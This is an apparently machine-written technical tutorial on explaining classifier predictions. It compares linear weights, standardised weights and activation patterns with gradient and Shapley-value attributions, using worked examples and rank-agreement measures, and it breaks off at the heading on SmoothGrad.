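# Explaining non-linear classifiers with gradients and Shapley values, and comparing the results with linear weights

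## What a feature attribution is and what it is compared with

A classifier is a function, usually learned from labelled examples, that assigns a case to a class based on the case's measured properties, called features. A hospital's classifier for bacterial infection might use a patient's temperature, white cell count, age, heart rate and days of cough. A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature, that explains a single prediction. In practice, people tend to rank the features by these numbers and look at the highest-ranked ones.

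A linear classifier already has something like a feature attribution, since it puts one weight on each feature. A non-linear classifier, such as a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, has no such weights, so an attribution method has to compute one from the classifier's behaviour. Linear weights are the obvious comparison for the result, but whether the two feature rankings should agree depends on what each of them measures.

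### Score, log-odds and probability

An attribution explains one number, the score, which whoever computes the attribution has to choose. The usual choices are the probability p of a class and the log-odds (or logit) of that class, ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, while log-odds can take any real value and are 0 when the probability is one half. To convert log-odds s back to a probability, use p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

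Converting log-odds to probability compresses differences near 0 and 1. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising them from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. A fever that adds one unit of log-odds therefore changes the probability a lot for a patient whose probability is near 0.5 and very little for one whose probability is already near 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit, while *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the class probability. Either choice is defensible, but it is a mistake to compare a feature ranking for one score with a ranking for the other and attribute the difference to the explanation method.

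### Why a non-linear classifier has no list of weights

A linear classifier computes

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where x is the list of feature values, w the list of weights and b a constant. In logistic regression, the most common linear classifier, f(x) is the log-odds. Raise feature j by one unit, hold the others still, and the score changes by wⱼ, whoever the patient is. Attribution is then uncontroversial. Take a reference, meaning an input (or a distribution of inputs) against which to compare the prediction, and call it x′. Feature j contributes wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), and these contributions add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′). *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats this as the canonical definition for linear models. Even here, though, the weight and the contribution are different numbers: a feature with an enormous weight contributes nothing for a patient whose value equals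 the reference value.

Unlike a linear weight, a feature's effect per unit in a non-linear model can vary because of curvature or interaction. With curvature, the effect depends on the feature's own value. If the score contains the term (temperature − 37)², an extra degree adds 5 to the score at 39 °C but subtracts 3 at 35 °C. With interaction, the effect depends on other features. If the score is x₁x₂, a one-unit rise in x₁ changes the score by x₂, which may be positive, zero or negative. A single number for the effect of x₁ must therefore be either its effect at a particular value of x₂ or an average over a set of values.

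An attribution also depends on the choice of reference. Sarpong and Commey work through f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the score is 1. Against the reference (0, 0), two standard methods both assign one half to each feature. Against the reference (1, 0), Integrated Gradients (a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from the reference to the input) assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs from its reference value. Neither attribution is wrong, and they differ only because the reference changed.

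*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) illustrates how a feature's importance depends on location, using a classifier trained on points in a plane where one class fills a right-angled triangle. Over the whole dataset, the two coordinates are equally important. Near the hypotenuse and the corners, both coordinates matter, but along each of the other two edges the classification depends almost entirely on one of them.

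### Four questions behind "which features matter"

People who ask which features matter may want to know different things, which call for different kinds of methods. When the infection classifier gives a patient a high score, a clinician may want to know how the score would change if the temperature reading were slightly higher. The prediction gradient, which is the vector of partial derivatives of the score with respect to the features, measures this. She may instead want to know why this patient's log-odds are 3 when a typical patient's are −1. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide that difference of 4 among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the log-odds when that feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added.

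Or she may be more interested in infection than in the classifier, and want to know which features are associated with the label. She then needs data with true labels, and can either measure association, for example with mutual information, or refit the model with and without the feature and compare predictive accuracy. Finally, she may want to know what would happen if somebody changed a feature in the world, which requires an experiment or causal assumptions strong enough to replace one.

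Changing a feature can change a classifier's score without changing the condition it is meant to detect. If a classifier uses temperature to detect infection, holding the thermometer in cold water lowers the reading and the score but does not affect the infection. Sarpong and Commey note that an attribution supports a causal interpretation only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that authors rarely state these assumptions.

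In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) formally define several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, and construct small cases where a feature is irrelevant in one sense but not another. One case amounts to two thermometers that always show the same reading, with a score that averages them. Changing either reading alone changes the score, but neither reading adds information about the label once the other is known. In another case, a cause affects the outcome only through a second measured feature. The cause doesn't help predict the outcome once the second feature is known, though changing the cause would still change the outcome.

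In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish a feature's association with the label on its own from its association given the other features. In their example, two fair coins are flipped and the label equals 1 when they differ. Neither coin alone carries any information about the label, but together they determine it. They argue that no importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at a time. Linear weights can also mislead readers when a feature is a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the label but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

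Gradients and the usual Shapley attributions do not use the true labels. Ewald and colleagues point out that the summary plots of SHAP, the most widely known Shapley-based method, depend only on the prediction function. An attribution can therefore describe a badly trained classifier accurately without being evidence about infections.

### Local attribution and global importance

A local attribution explains one prediction. Global importance is one number for each feature across a whole dataset, usually the mean of the absolute attributions. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, but loses the direction of the effect. Raskutti and colleagues show this cancellation with f = x₁x₂, where the average effect of x₁ is zero at every value of x₁ if x₂ averages zero regardless of x₁.

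Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed a gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds. Because the direction of each effect mattered, they ranked the substructures by mean signed gradient. Nine of the ten known toxifying substructures came out close to the top, and the five known detoxifying ones had a mean rank of 138 out of 142. The global ranking thus recovered established chemistry, but it was misleading for steroids, an exception that only the local attributions revealed. Epoxides are generally toxifying, but they had gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them, which matches an older laboratory finding that steroids are immune to the toxifying effect of epoxides.

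Linear weights are the same across the whole input space, so they should be compared with a global importance. This comparison usually uses the standardised weight, which is the weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its feature. A single patient's attribution should be compared with the linear contributions wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) for the same patient and reference. Comparing it with the raw weights mixes a local quantity with a global one, so any disagreement is close to meaningless.

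### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 24 considered the values from different methods not directly comparable, which is a reason to compare rankings instead. The interviewees looked at the top features (typically the first five to ten), their order and their signs.

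Suppose two methods give these global importances for the infection classifiers:

| Feature | Standardised weight, absolute | Rank | Mean absolute Shapley value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| White cell count | 0.9 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Days of cough | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Age | 0.4 | 4 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Heart rate | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |

Spearman rank correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Tied features each receive the average of the ranks they span, as in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026). Without ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. The differences here are 0, −2, 1, 1 and 0, so Σd² is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

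Top-k Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both top-k sets divided by the number in at least one. For k = 3, the sets are {temperature, white cell count, cough} and {temperature, cough, age}. They share two features and contain four between them, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Krishna and colleagues use a similar measure, feature agreement, which divides by k and would give 2/3, so anyone quoting a "top-3 overlap" should give the formula. Both measures depend only on which features are in the top k, not on their order.

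Rank-biased overlap takes account of order and puts most weight on the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced it for comparing lists such as search-engine results. At each depth d, take the share A_d of the top d items that the two lists have in common. The measure is a weighted average of these shares,

(1 − q)(A₁ + qA₂ + q²A₃ + …),

where q, the persistence, lies between 0 and 1; a small q concentrates the weight at the top. For a finite list of n features, Hwang and colleagues set q = 1 − 1/n and add a closing term qⁿAₙ, so that identical rankings score exactly 1. In the example the shares are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, q is 0.8, and the result is 0.88.

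The three measures can give different results for the same pair of rankings. If two rankings of five features differ only by a swap of the first two features, or only by a swap of the last two, Spearman correlation is 0.9 and top-3 Jaccard is 1 in both cases. Rank-biased overlap is 0.80 for the swap at the top and 0.97 for the swap at the bottom.

Spearman and Jaccard can differ greatly when there are many features. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether a shipment goes by air or by surface, and ranked 47 features for each model by mean absolute SHAP value. Spearman correlations between the models' rankings lay between 0.83 and 0.98, but the top-5 Jaccard overlap averaged 0.44 and fell as low as 0.11, which means that two models' top fives shared only one feature. The correlations were high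 because most of the 47 features barely mattered in any of the models. Reporting Spearman alone would therefore have misled anyone who acts on the top features.

All of these measures ignore sign if the rankings use absolute values, so two methods that give every feature opposite signs can still score a perfect 1. How ties are handled also matters for all of them, because many features may have an importance of exactly zero. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that breaking ties by document identifier inflates the similarity of search rankings, since tied documents then fall in the same order in both lists. Breaking ties by column order would inflate the similarity of feature rankings in the same way.

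### From feature selection to SHAP

For a long time, people explained classifiers either by reading the weights of a simple model or by selecting features for a whole dataset. Some kept using linear models even where they were less accurate, because their weights could be read. In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues found that feature selection and the pruning of neural-network inputs identified only the features that mattered across a whole dataset, and they named decision trees as the one kind of classifier that explained individual cases. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko, had begun to explain individual predictions in 2008 by measuring how a prediction changed when they withheld features from the model. Baehrens and colleagues proposed explaining a prediction with the gradient of the class probability at the input, and gave an approximation for classifiers that output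 only a label.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a framework that uses Shapley values, from 1950s game theory, to attribute a prediction to features. They showed that six existing methods all explained a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, and that only Shapley values satisfied three properties they considered desirable. But when Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists five years later, 22 said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen them disagree.

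## Reading importance from the weights of a linear classifier

A linear baseline ranks features by the absolute size of their weights in a logistic regression. Before fitting, each feature is standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training data. The strength of any penalty on the weights is chosen by cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding out part of the training data and measuring how well the model predicts it. Accuracy should be checked on fresh data before the features are ranked, because the weights of a classifier that does no better than chance reflect only chance patterns in the training set.

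The result shows how strongly the classifier responds to each feature. It doesn't show how closely each feature is related to the label, though people often read it that way. Even the best possible linear classifier can put its largest weight on a feature unrelated to the label.

### Units and standardised weights

Suppose the infection classifier has a weight of 1.5 on temperature in degrees Celsius. Each extra degree adds 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of infection by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If the hospital switched to Fahrenheit, the same model would have a weight of 0.83, because a Fahrenheit degree is smaller. Neither weight is comparable with the weight on age, because age is measured in years.

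| Feature and unit | Raw weight | Standard deviation | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, °C | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| White cell count, cells per microlitre | 0.0002 | 4,500 | 0.9 |
| Cough, days | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Age, years | 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Heart rate, beats per minute | 0.005 | 20 | 0.1 |

White cell count ranks last by raw weight. Recording it in thousands of cells per microlitre would change its weight to 0.2 and move it to second place without changing any predictions. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation cancels the unit, since a unit that makes the weight a thousand times smaller makes the standard deviation a thousand times larger. The result, called the standardised weight, is the change in log-odds when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

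Standardised weights depend on the dataset, though, because each weight is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation. In a ward that admits only feverish patients, temperature might have a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised weight would then fall to 0.6, and white cell count would rank first if its standard deviation stayed the same, even though the classifier had not changed. Anyone comparing standardised weights with mean absolute Shapley values should therefore compute both on the same patients.

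Rare yes/no features also look unimportant after standardising. If 1% of patients have an immune deficiency, that feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight of 3 would multiply those patients' odds by 20, but the standardised weight would be only 0.3, lower than the one for age. The standardised weight is a fair summary of the feature's effect across the whole dataset, but it understates the effect for patients who have the condition.

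### How correlated features share or trade weight

A weight measures a feature's effect with the other features held fixed, so it depends on which other features are in the model. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that an informative feature can get a weight of zero because other features suffice without it.

Suppose the hospital records temperature with two thermometers that always agree. Any two weights that sum to 1.5 then give the same predictions, whether they are 1.5 and 0, 0.75 and 0.75, or 10 and −8.5. The data determine only the sum. If the thermometers agree almost perfectly, an unpenalised fit settles on one split, but that split depends on tiny chance differences between the readings. A new sample of patients could then produce very different weights, perhaps with opposite signs.

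Adding a penalty for large weights to the fitting objective settles the split. An L2 penalty (ridge) adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights. That sum is 2.25 for the split 1.5 and 0 but 1.125 for an equal split, so ridge divides the weight equally between the thermometers. An L1 penalty (lasso) adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights, which is 1.5 for both splits, so slight differences in the data or details of the software determine which one results. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of two equally informative measurements of brain activity, from which the lasso may pick one arbitrarily.

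The two penalties lead to quite different rankings. If we ignore the overall shrinkage that any penalty causes, ridge gives each thermometer a standardised weight of 0.6. Both rank below white cell count at 0.9, although temperature is still the most influential quantity in the model. The lasso ranks one thermometer first with a weight of 1.2 and the other last with 0. The second thermometer could replace the first with no loss of accuracy, but a reader of the lasso ranking might conclude that it is useless.

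Units also affect how a penalised fit splits the temperature effect between the thermometers. If one thermometer reads in Fahrenheit, its weight can be smaller for the same effect, so its penalty is smaller. Ridge then assigns it 76% of the effect, and the lasso assigns it all of the effect. Standardising therefore has to come before a penalised fit, because rescaling the weights afterwards fixes their units but not the split.

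An L2 penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that the weights are normally distributed around zero, so the fitted weights depend on that belief as well as the data. Refitting on resampled data shows which ranks are stable. For a group of highly correlated features, it is safer to report one importance for the whole group. In the case of the two thermometers, the combined effect stays at 1.5 however the fit divides it between them.

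### A large weight on an unrelated feature

Unlike duplicated features, suppressor variables can get weight without being related to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease whose prevalence is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a reading that is ordinary in an old patient can be suspicious in a young one. A classifier can correct for this by subtracting the part of the reading that age accounts for. To do so, it needs a weight on age, even though age alone does not help predict the disease.

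Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduced the problem to two features. The label z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = z + η₁,  x₂ = η₂,

where η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero. In one of their settings, the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation between the two noise terms is 0.8. A classifier that had only x₂ would be right half the time.

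When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best possible classifier is linear, and its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹m, where m is half the difference between the class means. Here m = (1, 0), because the classes differ only in x₁. Inverting the 2 × 2 matrix gives

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise and c is their correlation. With these numbers the ratio is −0.8 × 0.894 / 0.707 = −1.01. Scaled so that their squares sum to 1, the weights are about 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂.

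The feature unrelated to the label, x₂, gets the larger weight, and using it improves classification. The two noise terms tend to rise and fall together, so subtracting 1.01 times x₂ from x₁ cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29. With normally distributed noise, a classifier using x₁ alone gets 87% of cases right, while one using both features gets 97%. These weights belong to the optimal classifier, so more training data would not remove the weight on x₂.

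Standardising helps somewhat. The standard deviation of x₁ is √(1 + 0.8) = 1.34, because x₁ varies with both the label and the noise, and the standard deviation of x₂ is 0.71. The standardised weights are therefore about 0.94 and −0.50, which puts x₁ first. This ranking always holds in this set-up, because the absolute standardised weights are in the ratio √(1 + s₁²) to |c|s₁, and the first term is always larger. But the standardised weight of x₂ is still non-zero whenever the noise terms are correlated.

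With more features, a suppressor can also have a larger weight than features that are related to the label. If we add a third feature equal to 0.2z plus independent noise with variance 1, it would classify 58% of cases correctly on its own, but its standardised weight would be about a twelfth of x₂'s.

The sign of a weight can also mislead. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with negatively correlated noise terms, where the optimal weight of the unrelated channel is twice that of the informative one and has the same sign. The unrelated channel therefore looks like stronger evidence for the same class. The problem also affects non-linear methods. Wilming and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients and SHAP also give x₂ a non-zero value in their example.

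### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights of a linear model, which describe how to combine the features into a score, into a measure of association called an activation pattern. This pattern describes how strongly each feature reflects the score.

Let s = w·x be the score, with the features centred so that their means are zero. Write each feature as a multiple of the score plus a remainder,

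xⱼ = aⱼs + εⱼ,

where the remainder εⱼ is uncorrelated with s. Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Cov(xⱼ, s) = aⱼ Var(s). Since s is a weighted sum of the features, Cov(xⱼ, s) is also the sum of Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)wₖ over all features k, which is the j-th entry of Cov(x)w. Hence

a = Cov(x)w / Var(s).

The divisor is the same for every feature, so Cov(x)w is enough for a ranking. In the suppressor example, the variance of x₁ is 1.8, that of x₂ is 0.5 and their covariance is 0.506. The two entries are

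x₁: 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.91

x₂: 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0.

The pattern's value for x₂ is exactly zero. The full covariance is Σ + mmᵀ and the optimal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹m, so their product is always a multiple of m, whose second entry is zero. Wilming and colleagues use only the noise covariance Σ in their formula for the pattern, which gives 0.20 for x₁ instead of 0.91 and still gives zero for x₂.

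If the features are uncorrelated, the pattern is each weight multiplied by the variance of its feature. If the features are also standardised, the weights and the pattern produce the same ranking, and the weights can safely be read as measures of association. Haufe and colleagues think that real brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated features, and hospital data would not either.

The pattern also depends on the features' units, so a covariance with temperature is larger in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. This does not matter for brain sensors that all measure the same quantity. For mixed features like those of the infection classifier, dividing by each feature's standard deviation removes this dependence by turning the covariance into a correlation with the score. However, noise in a feature lowers its correlation but not its covariance.

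Haufe and colleagues measured both effects in a simulation with 64 channels. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples by mixing a signal related to the label with a much stronger distractor and random noise, then correlated each method's output with the true signal pattern. The weights of unpenalised logistic regression reached a correlation of 0.44. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76, but all the weight vectors still had large entries in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. Those entries were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. The activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99, whichever penalty the classifier had used. Simply correlating each channel with the label reached 0.87.

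However, the exact zero for x₂ depends on the classifier being optimal. A worse classifier that uses x₁ and ignores x₂, with w = (1, 0), has the pattern (1.8, 0.51). Here x₂ gets a substantial value although it is unrelated to the label, because the score still contains the noise η₁, with which x₂ is correlated. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly extracted signal leads to a poor pattern, and advise checking the classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

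### A benchmark with known answers

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, turned the suppressor example into a test for explanation methods. They generated 8 × 8 pixel images as a weighted sum of a signal, a distractor and correlated noise. The signal depends on the class and appears in the upper left and lower left. The distractor is independent of the class and appears in the upper left and upper right. They define a pixel as important if it contains the signal, so any importance assigned to the right half of the image is a mistake by this definition.

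The researchers varied the signal's share of the mixture over five values from 0 to 0.08 and split the rest equally between the distractor and the noise. At each level they created 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each. With no signal, the classifiers reached about 60% accuracy on the training images and 50% on the held-out ones, which shows why a ranking needs to be checked on fresh data. With a signal share of 0.08, the classifiers were almost perfect.

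The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel gets a higher importance than a randomly chosen unimportant one. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Because a classifier may legitimately ignore some informative pixels, the researchers also measured precision at a high threshold, which penalises false alarms more than omissions. The methods ranked similarly on both measures.

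At the highest signal level, activation patterns and two methods that extend them to neural networks came close to a perfect score. The correlation of each pixel with the classifier's output scored next highest. SHAP, run with an option that accounts for correlations, did moderately well. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures the loss of accuracy, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input, both levelled off near 0.6. The importance given by the raw weights was considerable in the upper right corner, where only the distractor and noise were present. Permutation importance was even higher in that corner than in the lower left, where the signal appeared without any distractor.

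These results are strong evidence that most popular attributions do not measure association with the label, but weaker evidence that the attributions are wrong. The benchmark defines an important pixel as one associated with the label, which is what an activation pattern estimates, so the pattern was likely to score best. The classifiers used the upper right corner to cancel the distractor, and a method that reported this accurately scored lower as a result.

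### What the model uses and what its output is associated with

Whether that loss of points is fair depends on what the reader wants to know. In the blood pressure example, a doctor who sees age ranked first may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor for the disease. Wilming and colleagues argue that people commonly read importance this way, so a feature with no statistical relation to the label should not count as important.

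An engineer who maintains the classifier needs the weights to predict how a sensor fault would affect the score. If a faulty sensor for x₂ reads one unit too high, the score falls by 0.71 for every case. Positive cases averaged 0.70 before the fault, so their average drops to just below zero and the classifier misses about half of them. The activation pattern doesn't show this effect because its entry for x₂ is zero.

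In *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) showed the same limitation with real data. They trained two linear models to predict age from the brain scans of 2,600 people. They forced one model's weights to zero outside a box-shaped region around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, and the other's to zero outside one hemisphere. Both models predicted age nearly as well as an unrestricted one, with average errors within 6% of its own. Their activation patterns looked very similar and covered areas that the models had never used.

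This is because the pattern is the covariance of each feature with the score, so the weights influence it only through the predictions. Two models with the same predictions have the same pattern, even if they compute those predictions differently. In least-squares regression the weights are Cov(x)⁻¹Cov(x, y), where y is the label, so the pattern Cov(x)w is Cov(x, y), which anyone can compute without training a model.

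Mauri and colleagues conclude that the pattern should not be used to explain how a model makes its predictions. That seems right, but it is not an objection to using the pattern as a summary of association, which is how Haufe and colleagues presented it. The pattern is not a causal effect either. The bone-strength study *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) states this when introducing the patterns it uses to interpret its linear models.

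It therefore makes sense to report both the weight and pattern columns for a linear baseline. A large standardised weight with a pattern near zero suggests a suppressor. A small weight with a large pattern suggests a feature that is associated with the score but largely redundant given the others, like the second thermometer under an L1 penalty. The weights are the right column to compare with an attribution that explains the model's behaviour.

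### Current practice in brain research

Neuroscientists now often convert weights to patterns. Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, recorded the magnetic fields of 28 people's brains while they chose between familiar and new pictures for a reward. At each moment, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty distinguished exploratory choices from choices of a familiar, rewarding option. The researchers converted its weights to activation patterns because the classifier can give weight to brain areas that only help cancel correlated noise. They used only the absolute values because they considered the signs sensitive to arbitrary factors, such as how the classes were coded.

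They describe the resulting maps as showing genuine physiological engagement. The patterns support the claim that activity in a region varies with the classifier's output, but they cannot show that the classifier relied on that region. Also, an absolute value computed from noisy data will be above zero even where the true association is zero.

Buianova and Pat (2026) applied this idea to non-linear models in *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition*. They used ensembles of decision trees to predict a general cognition score for more than 30,000 people. These models have no weights to convert, so they correlated each of 317 body measures with the predicted score. Fat infiltration in the thigh muscles had the strongest negative correlations (−0.41 to −0.44), and the height of the lower spine had one of the strongest positive ones (0.43).

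This method works for any model that produces a score, but it captures only linear association. If a classifier's score contained the term (temperature − 37)² and temperatures were spread evenly on both sides of 37 °C, the correlation between temperature and that term would be zero, even if the classifier relied heavily on it. Like the linear version, this method also cannot distinguish a measure that the trees use from one that is only correlated with it.

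## Computing gradients of the prediction, at a point and along a path

The prediction gradient at an input consists of the slope of the score with respect to each feature. For a linear score these slopes are the weights, but for a non-linear score they vary from input to input.

Suppose a non-linear infection classifier uses only t, the temperature in degrees above 37 °C, and d, the days of cough. Its log-odds are

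s = −4 + t² + 0.25td.

A patient at 39 °C who has coughed for four days has t = 2 and d = 4, so the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 0.88. The partial derivatives of the log-odds are 2t + 0.25d for temperature and 0.25t for cough. For this patient they are 5 per degree and 0.5 per day. For a patient at 37 °C with the same cough they are 1 and 0, so another day of coughing would not change that patient's log-odds.

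The software that trains neural networks can compute every partial derivative in one backward pass. If a classifier can only be queried, one can estimate each derivative by raising and lowering the feature by a small amount h and dividing the difference between the two scores by 2h. This takes two queries per feature. Neither approach helps with decision trees, because a tree's score is constant between its thresholds, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds.

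### The gradient of a class probability

Baehrens and colleagues called the gradient of the class probability an explanation vector. With two classes, they differentiate the probability of the positive class. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature would raise that probability, and the size of the entry is the rate of increase. With several classes, they differentiate the probability that the case does *not* belong to the predicted class, so a positive entry means that a small increase in the feature would make the predicted class less probable. Interpreting the sign of an entry therefore requires knowing which probability was differentiated.

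The mutation study described earlier used the two-class version. It had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and used 2,000 of them to train a Gaussian process classifier, which outputs a probability that can be differentiated exactly. The classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.84. Nine of the ten toxifying substructures were near the top of the ranking, with a mean rank of 19 out of 142. The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked only 81st, which Baehrens and colleagues attributed to how few training compounds contained it. A gradient describes what the model learned, so it could not reveal a toxic effect that the model had not learned.

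The gradients also suggested that another toxifying group, aliphatic nitrosamine, may have a weaker effect in steroids than in other compounds. The researchers knew of no earlier discussion of this in the pharmaceutical literature, and the hypothesis would need to be tested in a laboratory. The features in this study were substructure counts, which change only in whole numbers. For counts and yes/no features, the gradient extrapolates from a tiny change that cannot happen, so it is often more sensible to compute the score with and without the feature.

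### Classifiers that output only a label

Some classifiers output only a class label. The label is constant on either side of the decision boundary, so it has no useful gradient. A support vector machine computes a numerical score before it picks a class, but with the usual RBF kernel, the part of the score that depends on the input fades to zero far from the training data. The gradient of the score can therefore point the wrong way on the outer side of a cluster.

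Baehrens and colleagues instead fit a stand-in, a Parzen window classifier, to the labels the original classifier assigns. For an input z, each training point xᵢ gets the weight exp(−|z − xᵢ|² / 2σ²), so points near z count most. The estimated probability of a class at z is the share of the total weight that belongs to points with that label. They choose the width σ for which the two classifiers disagree least often.

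The gradient of this stand-in has a simple form. Let m₁ be the weighted average of the points labelled 1, with the weights just defined, and m₀ that of the points labelled 0. Differentiating the logarithm of each class's total weight gives (m₁ − z)/σ² and (m₀ − z)/σ², so the gradient of the log-odds is

(m₁ − m₀) / σ².

It points from the nearby cases of one class towards the nearby cases of the other.

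The researchers tested this on a dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species, described by the length and width of their petals and sepals. The task was to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the four most similar training flowers, misclassified 4 of 50 test flowers (8%). The best stand-in imitated this classifier with an error of 3%. Petal length and width mattered most, but in opposite directions for the other two species. *Setosa* flowers differed from *versicolor* by having smaller petals and *virginica* flowers by having larger ones, so a single weight on petal length cannot express both differences.

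A second test used a support vector machine with a 5% test error to classify handwritten twos and eights. The stand-in's predictions differed from the machine's on 2% of the test images. For many twos, the gradient highlighted the missing strokes that would turn the digit into an eight. However, moving an image along its gradient did not always bring it into the other class, partly because the researchers kept the original direction instead of recomputing the gradient at each step.

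The stand-in's main drawback is that it depends only on labels. Two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations, even if one is nearly certain and the other is close to undecided. If a classifier provides probabilities, differentiating those is better.

### Log-odds or probability

By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the log-odds s multiplied by dp/ds = p(1 − p). For the patient with a probability of 0.88, this factor is 0.105, and the gradient's components change from 5 and 0.5 to 0.52 and 0.05. Every feature gets the same positive factor, so the signs and the ranking of the features stay the same for this patient.

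When gradients are averaged over patients, log-odds and probabilities can rank the features differently, because the factor relating the two gradients is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.02 at 0.98. Suppose one patient has a probability of 0.5 and log-odds gradients of 1 for temperature and 2 for cough, in units of one standard deviation. Another has a probability of 0.98 and gradients of 4 and 0.5. The mean absolute log-odds gradients are 2.5 for temperature and 1.25 for cough, but the mean absolute probability gradients are 0.16 and 0.25, so the ranking reverses. A global importance based on probabilities mostly reflects patients whose predicted probabilities are near 0.5. That may be what a hospital wants if it cares about which features could change a decision, but it should choose this measure deliberately.

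With three or more classes, neural networks usually compute one raw score per class and then convert these scores into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey allow explaining the raw score of a class instead of its probability. A feature that raises every raw score by the same amount has a large gradient on each of them but no effect on any probability, so rankings from the raw score and from the probability can differ even for a single input. The log-odds of the class avoid this problem because they depend only on its probability.

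### Units, and multiplying the gradient by the input

Like raw weights, gradients depend on the features' units, and multiplying them by the features' standard deviations makes them comparable. With the standard deviations from the earlier table (0.8 °C and 5 days), gradients of 5 per degree and 0.5 per day become 4.0 and 2.5, which are local counterparts of standardised weights.

Another common practice is to multiply the gradient by the feature's value. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that this makes sense if importance means a contribution to the total score, since feature j contributes wⱼxⱼ to the score of a linear model. However, a feature whose value is zero always gets zero importance. If an image format encodes black as 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

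The product also depends on where the scale starts, so its value means little. For the patient at 39 °C, the gradient times the temperature is 5 × 39 = 195. In Fahrenheit, the gradient is 2.78 and the temperature is 102.2, so the product is 284. Multiplying the gradient by the difference from a reference temperature removes this dependence. With a reference of 37 °C, the difference is 2 °C or 3.6 °F, and the product is 10 in both units.

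The gradient and gradient times difference can also have different signs. If more days of cough raise the score, the gradient for cough is positive for everyone. Gradient times difference is negative for a patient who has coughed for fewer days than the reference patient, because the shorter cough lowers the score.

### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

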